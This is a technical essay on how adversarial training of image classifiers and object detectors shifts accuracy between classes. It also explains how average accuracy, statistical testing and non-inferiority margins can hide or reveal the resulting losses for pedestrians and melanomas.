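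The attacker's best move against a point of the harder class is to subtract 0.5 from both coordinates, which shifts the point 0.71 along the line toward the boundary. The attacker adds 0.5 to both coordinates of a point of the easier class. The centres of the attacked points are therefore at 2.12 and −2.12, and the hardened model uses the best threshold for those centres. The equation for that threshold becomes *t*² + 12.73*t* + 3.11 = 0, which gives *t* ≈ −0.25.

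The unaltered points have not moved, but the threshold has shifted 0.15 toward the harder class. The table shows the result, along with two larger training radii for comparison.

| Training radius | Threshold | Clean error, harder class | Clean error, easier class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | −0.40 | 1.12% | 0.76% | 0.94% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.48% | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 1.0 | −0.07 | 2.01% | 0.29% | 1.15% |
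| 1.5 | +0.20 | 3.15% | 0.12% | 1.64% |

The threshold moves because the harder class's extra room depends on the distance between the centres. When the centres are far apart, the best threshold divides the gap roughly in proportion to the two spreads. As the attacker pushes the centres together, the gap narrows and this extra room shrinks. The easier class is also more tightly packed, so a small strip in a narrow gap contains more of its points, and assigning the strip to that class prevents more errors. At a radius of 1.5, the threshold is past the midpoint, on the harder class's side.

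Xu and colleagues proved that, in their model, adversarial training always raises the clean error of the harder, more scattered class and lowers that of the other. They also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on points sampled from the distribution, and in both cases the boundary moved toward the harder class.

### Is the gap a by-product of lower accuracy?

Hardening usually lowers average accuracy, and classes differ somewhat even in baseline models. But lower average accuracy does not explain the wider gap between classes in the example Xu and colleagues built to test this idea. At a radius of 0.5, the average clean error rises by only 0.05 percentage points, while the gap grows from 0.37 to 0.98 points. Nearly all of the change is a transfer of errors from the easier class to the harder one.

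This proves that the accuracy gap between classes can widen without much loss of average accuracy, but not that this is what happens in image classifiers. In the model, accuracy on clean inputs rises for the easier class, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell for all ten classes.

The other difference is how much robustness the model gains. Under an attack of radius 0.5, moving from the baseline threshold to the hardened one lowers the average robust error only from 3.99% to 3.87%, and it raises the harder class's robust error from 3.74% to 4.68%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, even cats gained some robustness.

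Both differences arise because hardening only moves a threshold in the model, whereas a real network also changes which image features it relies on and learns a boundary of almost any shape from a limited sample. Moving the model's threshold back would recover the baseline exactly. The model is good evidence for one mechanism, but it can't show how much of a real gap that mechanism accounts for.

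### What a larger radius does in theory

Ma and colleagues found that a larger training radius widens the gap in robust accuracy between classes, and they used a more general version of the model to explain why. Their two classes can differ in frequency as well as spread, and the attacker's radius at test time can exceed the training radius. With two classes, the variance of robust accuracy is a quarter of the squared gap. Under their theorem, this variance grows with the training radius whenever the class labeled −1 has at least as large a spread as the other.

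By the same reasoning as in the worked example, a larger training radius moves the boundary further toward the more scattered class, so robust error rises in that class and falls in the other. This matches the measurements, in which cats and deer lost robust accuracy as the training radius grew, while ships gained it.

The theorem also requires the more scattered class to start with the higher robust error, because the variance depends on the square of the gap and otherwise shrinks at first. In the worked example, the baseline model's robust error at a radius of 0.5 is 3.74% on the more scattered class and 4.25% on the easier one, because the baseline threshold lies so close to the easier class. As the training radius increases from zero, the variance therefore shrinks, reaches zero at a radius of about 0.12, and then grows. Clean accuracy always meets the condition, since the more scattered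 class starts out worse.

The formulas also show what happens when the spreads are equal. The difference between the classes then depends on a constant, *K*, which is proportional to

$$\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\sigma_-}{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_+}\right)$$

where α is the share of the data in class +1. With equal spreads and equally common classes, *K* is zero and so is the gap. With equal spreads and unequal frequencies, the rarer class does worse, and a larger training radius makes it worse still. The theorem therefore covers two different causes, scatter and rarity.

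### Rare classes and fragile features

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, studied rarity on its own. Their two classes have the same spread, but one is *R* times as common as the other. If the centres are a distance *m* either side of the midpoint and the standard deviation is 1, the best threshold lies

$$\frac{\log R}{2m}$$

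from the midpoint, on the rarer class's side. An attacker who pushes the centres together reduces *m*, so the hardened threshold lies deeper in the rarer class.

Hu and colleagues also explain why every class can lose accuracy. In one of their examples, each input has 52 features. Four of them average 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining 48 average 0.5 and −0.5. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.75, which is enough to reverse the sign of the 48 weaker averages, so the hardened classifier ignores those features. But together they help separate the classes on clean inputs, and ignoring them halves the distance between the classes, measured in standard deviations.

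If the two classes are equally common, adversarial training raises clean error from about 0.003% to 2.3% in both. If one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, the baseline misses fewer than one in 1,000 of either class. The hardened model misses half of the rarer class, while its error on the common class stays near 0.003%. Its overall clean error is about 6%, so a report could correctly state 94% accuracy for a model that misses half of the class that may matter most.

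Their theory divides the accuracy loss into a part that affects both classes alike and an extra part that affects the rarer one. This division depends on the Gaussian assumption. When Hu and colleagues used the Cauchy distribution instead, in which extreme values are common, hardening could leave the accuracy gap between the classes unchanged or even narrow it.

Their experiments were also mixed. They hardened classifiers on synthetic data, on MNIST digits, and on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with one class 2, 5 or 10 times as common as the other. Hardening widened the accuracy gap between the classes on all three datasets. On the synthetic data and MNIST, it widened the gap more when the imbalance was greater. For cats and dogs, it barely widened the gap at ratios of 5 and 10, because the baseline model already recognised almost none of the rarer class. A small change after hardening is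 therefore not reassuring if the baseline model was already failing on that class.

Hu and colleagues also found errors in Ma and colleagues' proof of another theorem, which says that adversarial training widens the robust-accuracy gap between equally scattered classes compared with normal training. Their criticism does not cover the proof of the result about the training radius.

Rarity can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, since every class there has the same number of images. The theory of Hu and colleagues predicts that two equally common classes with equal spreads will lose the same amount of accuracy. They saw unequal losses for equal numbers of cats and dogs, and attribute this to cats being much harder to learn. That doesn't explain what makes cats hard.

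### Classes with close neighbours

Benz and colleagues suggested that a class has low accuracy when another class has very similar features. They found that the confusion matrix of a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 was highly symmetric, meaning the model mistook one class for another about as often as the reverse. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups such as "people" and "reptiles", most mistakes stayed within a group, and the network almost never mistook people for reptiles.

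Another possible cause is that some classes depend on features an attacker can easily change. To test this, researchers built one dataset containing mainly fragile features and another containing mainly robust ones, then trained a network on each. The gaps between classes appeared with both, so fragile features alone probably don't determine which classes are weak.

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of similarity more directly. They trained robust classifiers on two five-class tasks that used the same cat images. The other four classes were animals in one task and non-animals in the other. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes among the animals and the highest among the non-animals. How hard cats are to classify robustly therefore depends on the classes the model has to tell them apart from.

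Lee and colleagues then extended the Gaussian model by varying the distance between the two centres. They proved that when the classes are further apart, the harder class has lower clean error in a baseline model and lower robust error in a hardened one, and the gap in error between the classes is smaller. To show how much distance matters, the table below repeats the worked example with the centres moved closer together, to (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and everything else unchanged, including the training radius of 0.5.

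| Centres | Model | Clean error, harder class | Clean error, easier class | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | Baseline | 1.12% | 0.76% | 0.37 |
| | Hardened | 1.48% | 0.50% | 0.98 |
| (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) | Baseline | 4.68% | 3.06% | 1.62 |
| | Hardened | 6.04% | 2.03% | 4.01 |

Hardening adds 0.35 points to the harder class's error when the classes are far apart and about 1.4 points when they are closer. The spreads are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the distance between the classes.

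Lee and colleagues tested the theory on photographs by training classifiers to tell birds from one other class at a time: deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. As the distance grew, the classifiers recognised birds better with both normal and robust training, and the accuracy gap between the two classes narrowed.

Lee and colleagues also compared distance and spread as explanations, using the ten CIFAR-10 classes in models hardened with TRADES. A class's average distance from the others correlated strongly with its robust accuracy, but its spread didn't appear to correlate with accuracy at all. This is the best evidence against spread as the main explanation. However, they measured distances inside the hardened models, and a model that often mistakes cats for dogs will tend to represent the two as close together, so some of the correlation may be circular. The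 experiment that changed which classes were grouped with cats avoids this problem, but it compared only two groupings, so it gives little evidence of how strongly distance matters.

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, partly avoid the circularity by plotting how a normally trained ResNet-18 represents the CIFAR-10 test images. Cats were close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks. They then attacked a hardened ResNet-18 and recorded the wrong labels. Most mistakes were among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. The attack could produce any wrong label, so the labels tend to show which class was easiest to reach.

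The plot is only suggestive evidence because it reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, and Zhi and colleagues warn that the method can distort distances between classes. They also offer a second explanation for the gap, that networks tend to concentrate on the classes that are easy to learn, but neither the plot nor the confusion matrix tests it.

Similarity helps explain why hardening reduced accuracy far more for birds than for horses in the measurements of Xu and colleagues, although the two classes had similar baseline errors. Birds belong to the cluster that Zhi and colleagues found, and horses don't. The five classes in that cluster also had the five highest clean errors after hardening in Xu and colleagues' experiment, even though the two studies used different training runs and slightly different networks. Frogs fit the pattern less well, because their error increased about as much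 as that of airplanes.

### Images that people would label differently

Classes can also overlap because people disagree about what an image shows. A small, blurred photograph might be a cat or a dog, and its label in the dataset is whichever one someone chose. This overlap could make adversarial training reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others.

A normally trained network can learn an odd example as a narrow exception. If a training image looks like a dog but is labelled "cat", the network can output "cat" for that image and "dog" for everything around it. Adversarial training penalises this because it requires the same label throughout the perturbation radius. The network must either widen the exception, and perhaps mislabel some ordinary dogs, or give it up and get the image wrong. It would face the same choice with correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a pedestrian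 in a costume. Classes with many odd or disputed images would then lose the most accuracy.

Disputed labels are a plausible explanation, but confusion matrices can't distinguish their effect from that of class similarity, since both produce mistakes between neighbouring classes. To separate them, researchers could collect several people's labels for each test image, then compare how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on images where the labellers agree and on images where they don't. If most of the loss fell on disputed images, labelling would account for some of it, and clearer labelling rules might recover that part.

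The remedy depends on the hazard. An engineer can set a rule for whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, and apply it throughout the data. But a biopsy may settle the diagnosis of a mole even when nothing visible in the photograph does. Relabelling won't help then, because the label is already correct and the image is still ambiguous.

Ordinary data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, could harm particular classes in a similar way. Engineers routinely crop images or change their colours but keep the original labels, assuming the labels still fit. That assumption can fail for one class while holding for the others. Cropping the bicycle out of a picture of a cyclist leaves a picture of a person still labelled "cyclist", and training on many such pictures would teach the model to call some pedestrians cyclists. Doctors use uneven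 colour as one sign of melanoma, so random colour changes could hide evidence that matters much more for melanoma than for harmless moles.

Some theory suggests that other training techniques could have this effect too. In their Gaussian model, Hu and colleagues showed that finding the best robust classifier amounts to linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and that the penalty grows with the radius. Such penalties are a standard way to prevent overfitting. The result covers only linear classifiers, but it suggests that a team should compare per-class recall before and after any substantial change in training, whether or not the change involves attacks.

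### Predicting which class will suffer

Similarity between classes is the best guide to which group of classes is at risk. An engineer can estimate it before hardening the model, from the baseline model's confusion matrix or from which classes the network represents close together. Similarity is much less useful for predicting which class in a similar pair will lose more, because distance is the same in both directions and the confusion that Benz and colleagues measured was nearly symmetric. On CIFAR-10, for example, cats were the weakest class in one hardened network and dogs in another.

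The Gaussian models predict a greater loss of accuracy for the class that is less common in the training data or whose members vary more. But the evidence that variation has this effect on real images is weak, and the Cauchy results show that rarity doesn't always have it.

A driving model may easily confuse pedestrians with cyclists, since both are images of people and a cyclist seen from the front may show little of the bicycle. Adversarial training will probably increase this confusion, but which class loses more accuracy will depend on how many examples of each the training data contain and how varied they are. Adding a separate cyclist class could itself lower pedestrian recall, because the model could then mistake pedestrians for cyclists. If the car brakes for both, confusing them mainly leads it to misjudge how fast the person will move. Confusing pedestrians with things the car ignores,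 such as signposts and shadows, matters more for safety.

Melanoma and benign moles are a worse case. The two classes look alike, so the loss of accuracy should be large. Melanomas are also rarer, so the decision boundary would tend to move toward them, and the hardened model would miss more melanomas while raising fewer false alarms. Because most test images are benign, average accuracy could stay the same or rise. Moving the decision threshold back would recover some of the missed melanomas, but not those the model could recognise only from features it lost in hardening.

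## How an average hides the loss, and how much testing reveals it

Average accuracy can hide those missed melanomas because each class counts toward it only in proportion to its share of the test cases, π_c. If *R_c* is the recall of class *c*, then

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_c \pi_c R_c$$

The same identity holds for robust accuracy and for any other score that averages over images. Shah and colleagues multiplied each class's certified score by the class's share of the images and added the results, which gave exactly the overall score for all 22 of their models.

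Average accuracy weights each class by its share of the test cases, so it can hide a large loss on a rare class. As an invented example, suppose pedestrians make up 5% of a camera's test cases, and adversarial training lowers recall on pedestrians from 96% to 88% and on everything else from 95.0% to 94.9%. Average accuracy falls by only half a point, from 95.05% to 94.56%, but the model now misses 12% of pedestrians instead of 4%. If adversarial training instead raises recall on everything else to 95.5%, average accuracy rises to 95.13%, even though the loss on pedestrians is just as large.

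Limiting the drop in average accuracy does little to protect a rare class. If the average may fall by *d* points and the other classes stay the same, class *c* can lose up to *d*/π_c points of recall, where π_c is its share of the cases. With a limit of one point, a class with 5% of the cases can lose 20 points, and a class with 1% can lose all of its recall. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) describes the extreme case, a classifier that never outputs the rare class. If that class makes up 5% of the data, the classifier still scores 95% accuracy. In the camera example, a model that missed every pedestrian and made no other mistake would score only 0.05 points below the baseline.

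The weights also depend on who collected the test set. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define a classifier's failure rate as the chance that it gets the next input wrong in actual use. They calculate it by dividing the possible inputs into small regions, estimating the error in each, and weighting each error by how often such inputs occur. They warn that training data often don't match use, because people usually collect similar numbers of each class. If half of the camera's test cases were pedestrians, the same two models would score 95.5% and 91.45%, a drop of four points instead of half a point. The balanced test set makes the loss easier to see, but it is a poor guide to how often the camera will be wrong on the road. Recall on pedestrians is the same with either mix if the pedestrians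 in the test set resemble those on the road.

Working with small regions could also reveal failures within a class, such as pedestrians at night. But many regions contain no labelled data, so Dong and colleagues use the label the model outputs most often in those regions. A model that is consistently wrong in such a region would therefore be counted as correct. This is a serious weakness for hazards, because dangerous situations are often ones that nobody has photographed.

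### What other summary measures hide

Several common measures give less weight to frequent classes than average accuracy does. The next table extends the version of the invented example in which every class except pedestrians improves. Traffic cones are the hardest class for both models. The cost-weighted row counts a missed pedestrian as ten errors and any other mistake as one.

| | Share of cases | Baseline | Hardened |
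|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian recall | 5% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Traffic cone recall | 5% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Vehicle recall | 40% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Empty road recall | 50% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Average accuracy | | 95.05% | 95.13% |
| Macro-average | | 91.88% | 90.25% |
| Worst-class accuracy | | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Cost-weighted errors per 100 cases | | 6.75 | 10.28 |

The macro-average, or balanced accuracy, gives every class's recall the same weight, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) explains. This makes it good at exposing models that ignore rare classes. *HS3-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for labelling every pixel of a driving scene, gives the example of a scene where 99% of pixels belong to one class. A model that always outputs that class has an average accuracy of 99% but a macro-average of 50%. However, gains in some classes can still hide a loss in another. With ten classes,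 an 8-point loss on pedestrians does not lower the macro-average if each of the other nine gains 0.9 points.

Worst-class accuracy can't be offset in this way, but it reflects only the lowest class. It rises in the table because cones, the weakest class before and after hardening, improved. Pedestrian accuracy could fall to 80.5% without affecting it. Shah and colleagues suggest passing a model only if its weakest class clears a threshold chosen for the application. A single threshold for all classes must be low enough for cones to pass, so it allows far too many missed pedestrians.

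Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, can also hide a drop in confidence. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score, and the car acts only on boxes above some threshold. To calculate average precision for pedestrians, testers lower the threshold step by step, record precision and recall at each step, and take the area under the resulting curve. Average precision therefore depends only on the order of the scores. If hardening reduced the confidence of every pedestrian box by the same amount, average precision would not change, but fewer of those boxes would clear the car's fixed threshold. Taking the mean over classes then hides losses just as the macro-average does. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses "average precision" differently, to mean the precision of each class at one threshold, averaged over the classes.

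Cost-weighted error makes some mistakes count more than others:

$$\text{cost}=\sum_c \pi_c \sum_j C_{cj}\,\Pr(\text{output } j \mid \text{true class } c)$$

Here *C_cj* is the cost of giving the label *j* to a member of class *c*. Dong and colleagues give a reason to distinguish mistakes by kind as well as by class, since labelling a red traffic light green endangers people, whereas other confusions of lights mainly affect performance. In the table, the cost rises by about half, and any weight above roughly 1.2 for a missed pedestrian would have revealed the loss. However, the quality of the measure depends on the costs someone chooses. Because it is a sum, a large enough improvement on low-cost mistakes can also still outweigh additional missed pedestrians.

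Drug trials have a similar problem with composite endpoints, which count a patient as having an event if any of several things happens. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that a drug can improve the composite while making its most important component worse. In one kidney trial it cites, 52% of the first events were doublings of a blood marker and 29% were deaths. The FDA therefore asks for results on every component, whatever the composite shows. The equivalent for a hardened model is to report recall for each class that matters to a hazard, alongside any summary measure.

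### False alarms

It is easy to improve recall alone. A model that outputs "pedestrian" for every image has 100% recall, and an engineer can raise any model's recall by lowering its confidence threshold for pedestrians.

Suppose the hardened camera model, with its recall of 88%, raises a false alarm on 1% of images without a pedestrian, and lowering its threshold to bring recall back to 96% increases that rate to 4%. In 10,000 images, 500 of them with pedestrians, false alarms increase from 95 to 380. A table of recalls would show no difference between this model and the baseline. But braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can cause a rear-end collision, and drivers may learn to ignore or switch off a system that does it often. For a skin-lesion classifier, the same change would mean more biopsies of harmless moles.

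Precision reflects false alarms, but it also depends on how common the class is. With a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision is 83% if pedestrians appear in 5% of images, and 49% if they appear in 1%. A safety argument should therefore give the false-alarm rate alongside recall, preferably converted into false alarms per hour of driving.

If the baseline and the hardened model have different false-alarm rates, part of the difference in their recall may come from their thresholds. Engineers can use data separate from the test set to choose thresholds that give both models the same false-alarm rate, and then compare recalls. They also need the recall at the threshold the product will use, because that recall determines how many pedestrians the car misses.

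### How many cases a claim needs

Per-class recall is harder to measure than average accuracy because the class has fewer test cases. Suppose a safety argument needs a miss rate below 1%. If the true miss rate is *p* and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs a test that a model with a 1% miss rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

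$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

So the test requires 299 pedestrians with no misses. The number required grows quickly as the limit gets tighter. The last column shows how many images a team would have to collect on average to find enough pedestrians if 5% of images contain one.

| Claimed limit on miss rate | Cases without a miss, 95% confidence | Cases without a miss, 99% confidence | Images to collect, 95% confidence |
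|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 580 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 59,900 |

When none of *n* patients has a side effect, medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the side effect's rate at 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends instead a formula that lets researchers choose the confidence level.

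The shortcut also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. This is useful because recall on pedestrians is itself an average over children, wheelchair users, people in dark clothing and other groups. If a test set contains 60 wheelchair users and the model misses none, their miss rate could still be as high as 5%. The true rate may be much lower than this upper limit, and lowering the limit requires testing more wheelchair users.

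*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a result of zero events. For a camera that detects pedestrians, that means asking who labelled the test images. If the labellers started from an earlier detector's boxes and overlooked the pedestrians it missed, the test could show no misses because its labels leave out the hard cases.

A test that allows no misses also rejects many good models. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by planning a larger test that tolerates some misses. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, they need 473 cases if they allow one miss and 913 if they allow four. They have to choose the number of cases and allowed misses before they see the results. A team that adds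 cases after each miss until the model passes has more than a 5% chance of approving a model that is over the limit.

When misses are common, the usual tool is a confidence interval around the measured recall:

$$R \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

With 299 cases and a recall of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.5 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 6,150 cases, because halving the width requires four times as many. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so the 34.8% clean error on cats that Xu and colleagues reported has a margin of error of about ±3 points.

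These calculations cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. A stronger attack could still succeed on every image where the first one failed.

### Frames from the same video

The formulas above assume independent cases, as do Dong and colleagues when they model successive inputs to a classifier. Driving data usually break this assumption. At 30 frames per second, a camera records 299 frames of one pedestrian in about ten seconds. A model that recognises that person in the first frame will probably do so in the rest, so the clip is much closer to one case than to 299.

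Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the data contain *m* frames of each person, and the correlation between the outcomes for two frames of the same person is ρ, then *n* frames are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Take 100 people with 30 frames each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames are worth about 194 cases, and with 0.9 they are worth about 111. A team that treated the frames as independent would believe it had enough data to show a miss rate below 0.1%, when it didn't have enough for 1%.

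Using one frame per person avoids most of the problem, though results for people filmed on the same street in the same weather may still be correlated. Video also shows what single frames can't, such as whether the model misses a person for half a second or for five. Testers can use this information by scoring each encounter as a whole, for example by counting a miss if the car doesn't detect the person in time to stop. They should also keep all frames of a person in either the training data or the test data, so that the model isn't tested on people it has already seen.

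### Comparing both models on the same pedestrians

A team that hardens a model usually wants to know how much recall changed, and it can measure the change more precisely by running both models on the same images. Suppose that it tests them on 1,000 independent pedestrians:

| | Hardened model recognises | Hardened model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline recognises | 860 | 60 |
| Baseline misses | 20 | 60 |

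The baseline recognises 920 pedestrians and the hardened model 880, so recall falls from 92% to 88%. The 60 newly missed pedestrians are the negative flips described earlier. If *b* is the number newly missed and *c* the number newly found, the drop and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a drop of 4 ± 1.7 points. If the team had tested each model on a different set of 1,000 pedestrians, the interval would have been ±2.6 points, and they would have needed almost 2,300 pedestrians per model to match the precision of the paired test. Pairing helps because some pedestrians are hard for both models, and in separate samples one model may happen to get more of them.

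The paired test also produces a list of 60 images to inspect. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 pedestrians were photographed at night, and that they account for 45 of the newly missed and 5 of the newly found. Recall then fell by 20 points at night and didn't change in daylight. The 4-point drop for all pedestrians hid this difference, just as average accuracy hid the drop for pedestrians.

The interval describes only these two trained models, so the team should test the exact version that it will install.

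### How large a loss is acceptable?

The lack of a statistically significant drop is poor evidence that accuracy did not fall. With 100 pedestrians, 6 newly missed and 2 newly found, the estimated drop is again 4 points, but the interval runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 9.5. One could accurately report no significant difference even though the data are compatible with a loss more than twice the estimate.

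Drug regulators handle this with non-inferiority trials. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005), these trials aim to show that a new product is not worse than an existing one by more than a small amount fixed in advance, called the margin. The whole 95% interval for the difference must lie on the acceptable side of the margin, so a good point estimate isn't enough. A small test gives a wide interval and fails, which puts the burden of proof on the team that wants the change.

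In the paired example, the hardened model would fail with a margin of 5 points, because the estimated drop is 4 points but the interval extends to 5.7. With 4,000 pedestrians and the same proportions, the interval would be 3.1 to 4.9 points and the model would pass, even though the test would show beyond reasonable doubt that it is worse than the baseline. The European Medicines Agency accepts this outcome and says that if it seems unacceptable, the margin was wrong. Many safety engineers would probably reject a 5-point margin here, since it lets the miss rate rise from 8% to 13%.

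The agency also rejects two reasons for widening the margin. One is that the study is small, which has no bearing on how much harm a loss would do. The other is that the existing product is very effective, since a large lead over a placebo doesn't make it acceptable to give up a large part of that lead. By the same reasoning, a hardened model shouldn't be allowed to lose more recall because its baseline had excellent recall. The margin should depend on the hazard and the miss rate that the whole system can tolerate.

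A non-inferiority test compares a model only with its predecessor, so small losses can add up over several updates. If the margin is 3 points and each of five updates loses 2, recall falls from 92% to 82% without any update failing its test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this bio-creep and studies it in simulations of automatic approval policies. It happened regularly under policies with no guarantee on their error rates, while two policies designed to control those rates limited it and still approved most useful changes. A simple safeguard is to compare every version with the original baseline as well as the previous version, and to set an absolute limit on the miss rate.

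### Claims about several hazards

A camera model may need tests for pedestrians, cyclists, children near schools and many other hazards. Whether running so many tests means each must be stricter than usual depends on what the team intends to claim.

Suppose the team tests the model in ten driving conditions, at 95% confidence each, and lets the car operate in whichever conditions the model passes. If the model's miss rate were exactly at the limit in all ten, each test would have a 5% chance of passing it wrongly, and the chance of at least one wrong pass would be about 40% if the tests were independent. The FDA calculates the same effect for drug trials, where each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is about 5% with two independent outcomes and about 22% with ten.

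The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With ten conditions, each test would run at 99.5% confidence, and showing a miss rate below 1% would take 528 cases per condition with no misses, instead of 299. The margin of 0.069 that Shah and colleagues give for their class scores includes such a correction because it covers all ten classes at once. For one class chosen in advance, the same formula gives 0.054.

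Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that researchers correct for multiple testing too often. Running more tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, but the error rate of each test stays at 5%, even in a study with millions of them. A researcher who draws a separate conclusion from each test therefore needs no correction, and adding one only makes real effects harder to detect. Rubin thinks a correction is needed when a researcher draws a joint conclusion that requires at least one of the tests to succeed.

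Rubin is right about someone who relies on a single claim. A city that wants to know only whether the car detects pedestrians in rain faces a 5% risk of error, however many other conditions the manufacturer tested. But the manufacturer operates the car in every condition that passed, so it needs to know the chance that at least one of them passed in error, and that chance grows with the number of tests. For a safety case that makes separate claims about separate hazards, the correction is therefore justified despite its drawbacks. The FDA adds that researchers must fix the outcomes and analyses before they see the data, since choosing them afterwards brings the problem back.

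Each test can stay at 95% confidence if the team makes one claim, that the model meets its limit for all ten hazards, and releases the model only if it passes every test. If the model exceeds the limit for at least one hazard, the claim is false, but the team would make it only if the model passed the test for that hazard, which happens at most 5% of the time. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* describes this as an all-or-none rule, and the FDA applies it to treatments that must succeed on several outcomes, such as migraine drugs that have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom.

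The all-or-none rule makes good models fail more often. If a drug has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has a 64% chance of succeeding on both. The FDA doesn't allow researchers to compensate by relaxing the individual tests and recommends a larger trial instead. A model with a true miss rate of 0.1% on each of ten hazards has a tenth of the miss rate that a 1% limit allows. If the team tests it on 299 cases per hazard and allows no misses, it has only a 5% chance of passing all ten tests. Testing 913 cases per hazard and allowing up to four misses keeps the same standard of proof and raises that chance to about 97%.

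## What studies of pedestrian detectors and skin-lesion classifiers report

To tell how hardening affects the detection of pedestrians or melanomas, a reader needs recall for that class on clean images, for both the baseline and the hardened model in the same study. Studies of hardened detectors and lesion classifiers tend instead to report an average over classes, or to score the hardened model only under attack. The missing numbers are easy to get. Mean average precision, for example, is the mean of one score per class, so anyone who publishes it has already calculated the score for pedestrians.

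### Hardening a model that has to find objects

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and label it. Tests usually count a pedestrian as found if a box labelled "pedestrian" has an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with the true box. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size that is a third of its width too far to one side scores exactly 0.5.

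A detector can miss a pedestrian by drawing no box, drawing the box in the wrong place or giving it the wrong label. A missing box is usually the most dangerous of these failures. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, show an example in which changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps caused the detector to lose the boxes for a person and a horse and to report a chair where there was none.

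The training loss of a simple detector has one part for the labels and one for the boxes:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + L_{\text{localisation}}$$

An attacker can try to raise either part. Zhang and Wang found that an attack on one also damages the other, because both rely on the same underlying network. But the pixel changes that raise one part most often differ from those that raise the other, so an attack on the sum can pull in two directions at once. Their training method avoids this by treating the two separately for each image:

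1. Add random noise within the perturbation radius.
2. Take one step that raises the classification loss, which gives one altered copy.
3. From the same starting point, take one step that raises the localisation loss, which gives a second copy.
4. Keep the copy with the higher total loss and train on it.

On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, a detector hardened this way had a clean mean average precision of 48.0. A detector given ordinary adversarial training on the summed loss scored 38.7 and was less robust.

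Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, studied YOLOv4, a fast detector that suits driving. Its loss has separate parts for box position, label and objectness, which is the model's confidence that a box contains any object. On the KITTI street scenes, a ten-step attack on objectness at a radius of 8/255 lowered the baseline's mean average precision from 80.10% to about 24%. Attacks on the box positions or the labels lowered it by only about 10 points each.

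The software can discard a box with a low objectness score, whatever its label, so an attack on objectness could make it miss a pedestrian. In Choi and Tian's example images, however, the objectness attack mainly produced false boxes. Mean average precision doesn't separate missed pedestrians from false alarms.

### The loss on clean images

Hardened detectors can lose a great deal of accuracy on clean images. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) used the same kind of detector as Zhang and Wang, SSD, and the same training radius, 8/255. Both teams also tested on MS-COCO, a larger collection with 80 kinds of object. The figures below are mean average precision on clean images, from 0 to 100, and the last column is calculated from them.

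| Study | Data | Baseline | Hardened | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | PASCAL VOC | 72.1 | 48.0 | 33% |
| Zhang and Wang | MS-COCO | 39.8 | 27.8 | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | PASCAL VOC | 75.2 | 51.3 | 32% |
| Chen and colleagues | MS-COCO | 45.1 | 23.7 | 47% |

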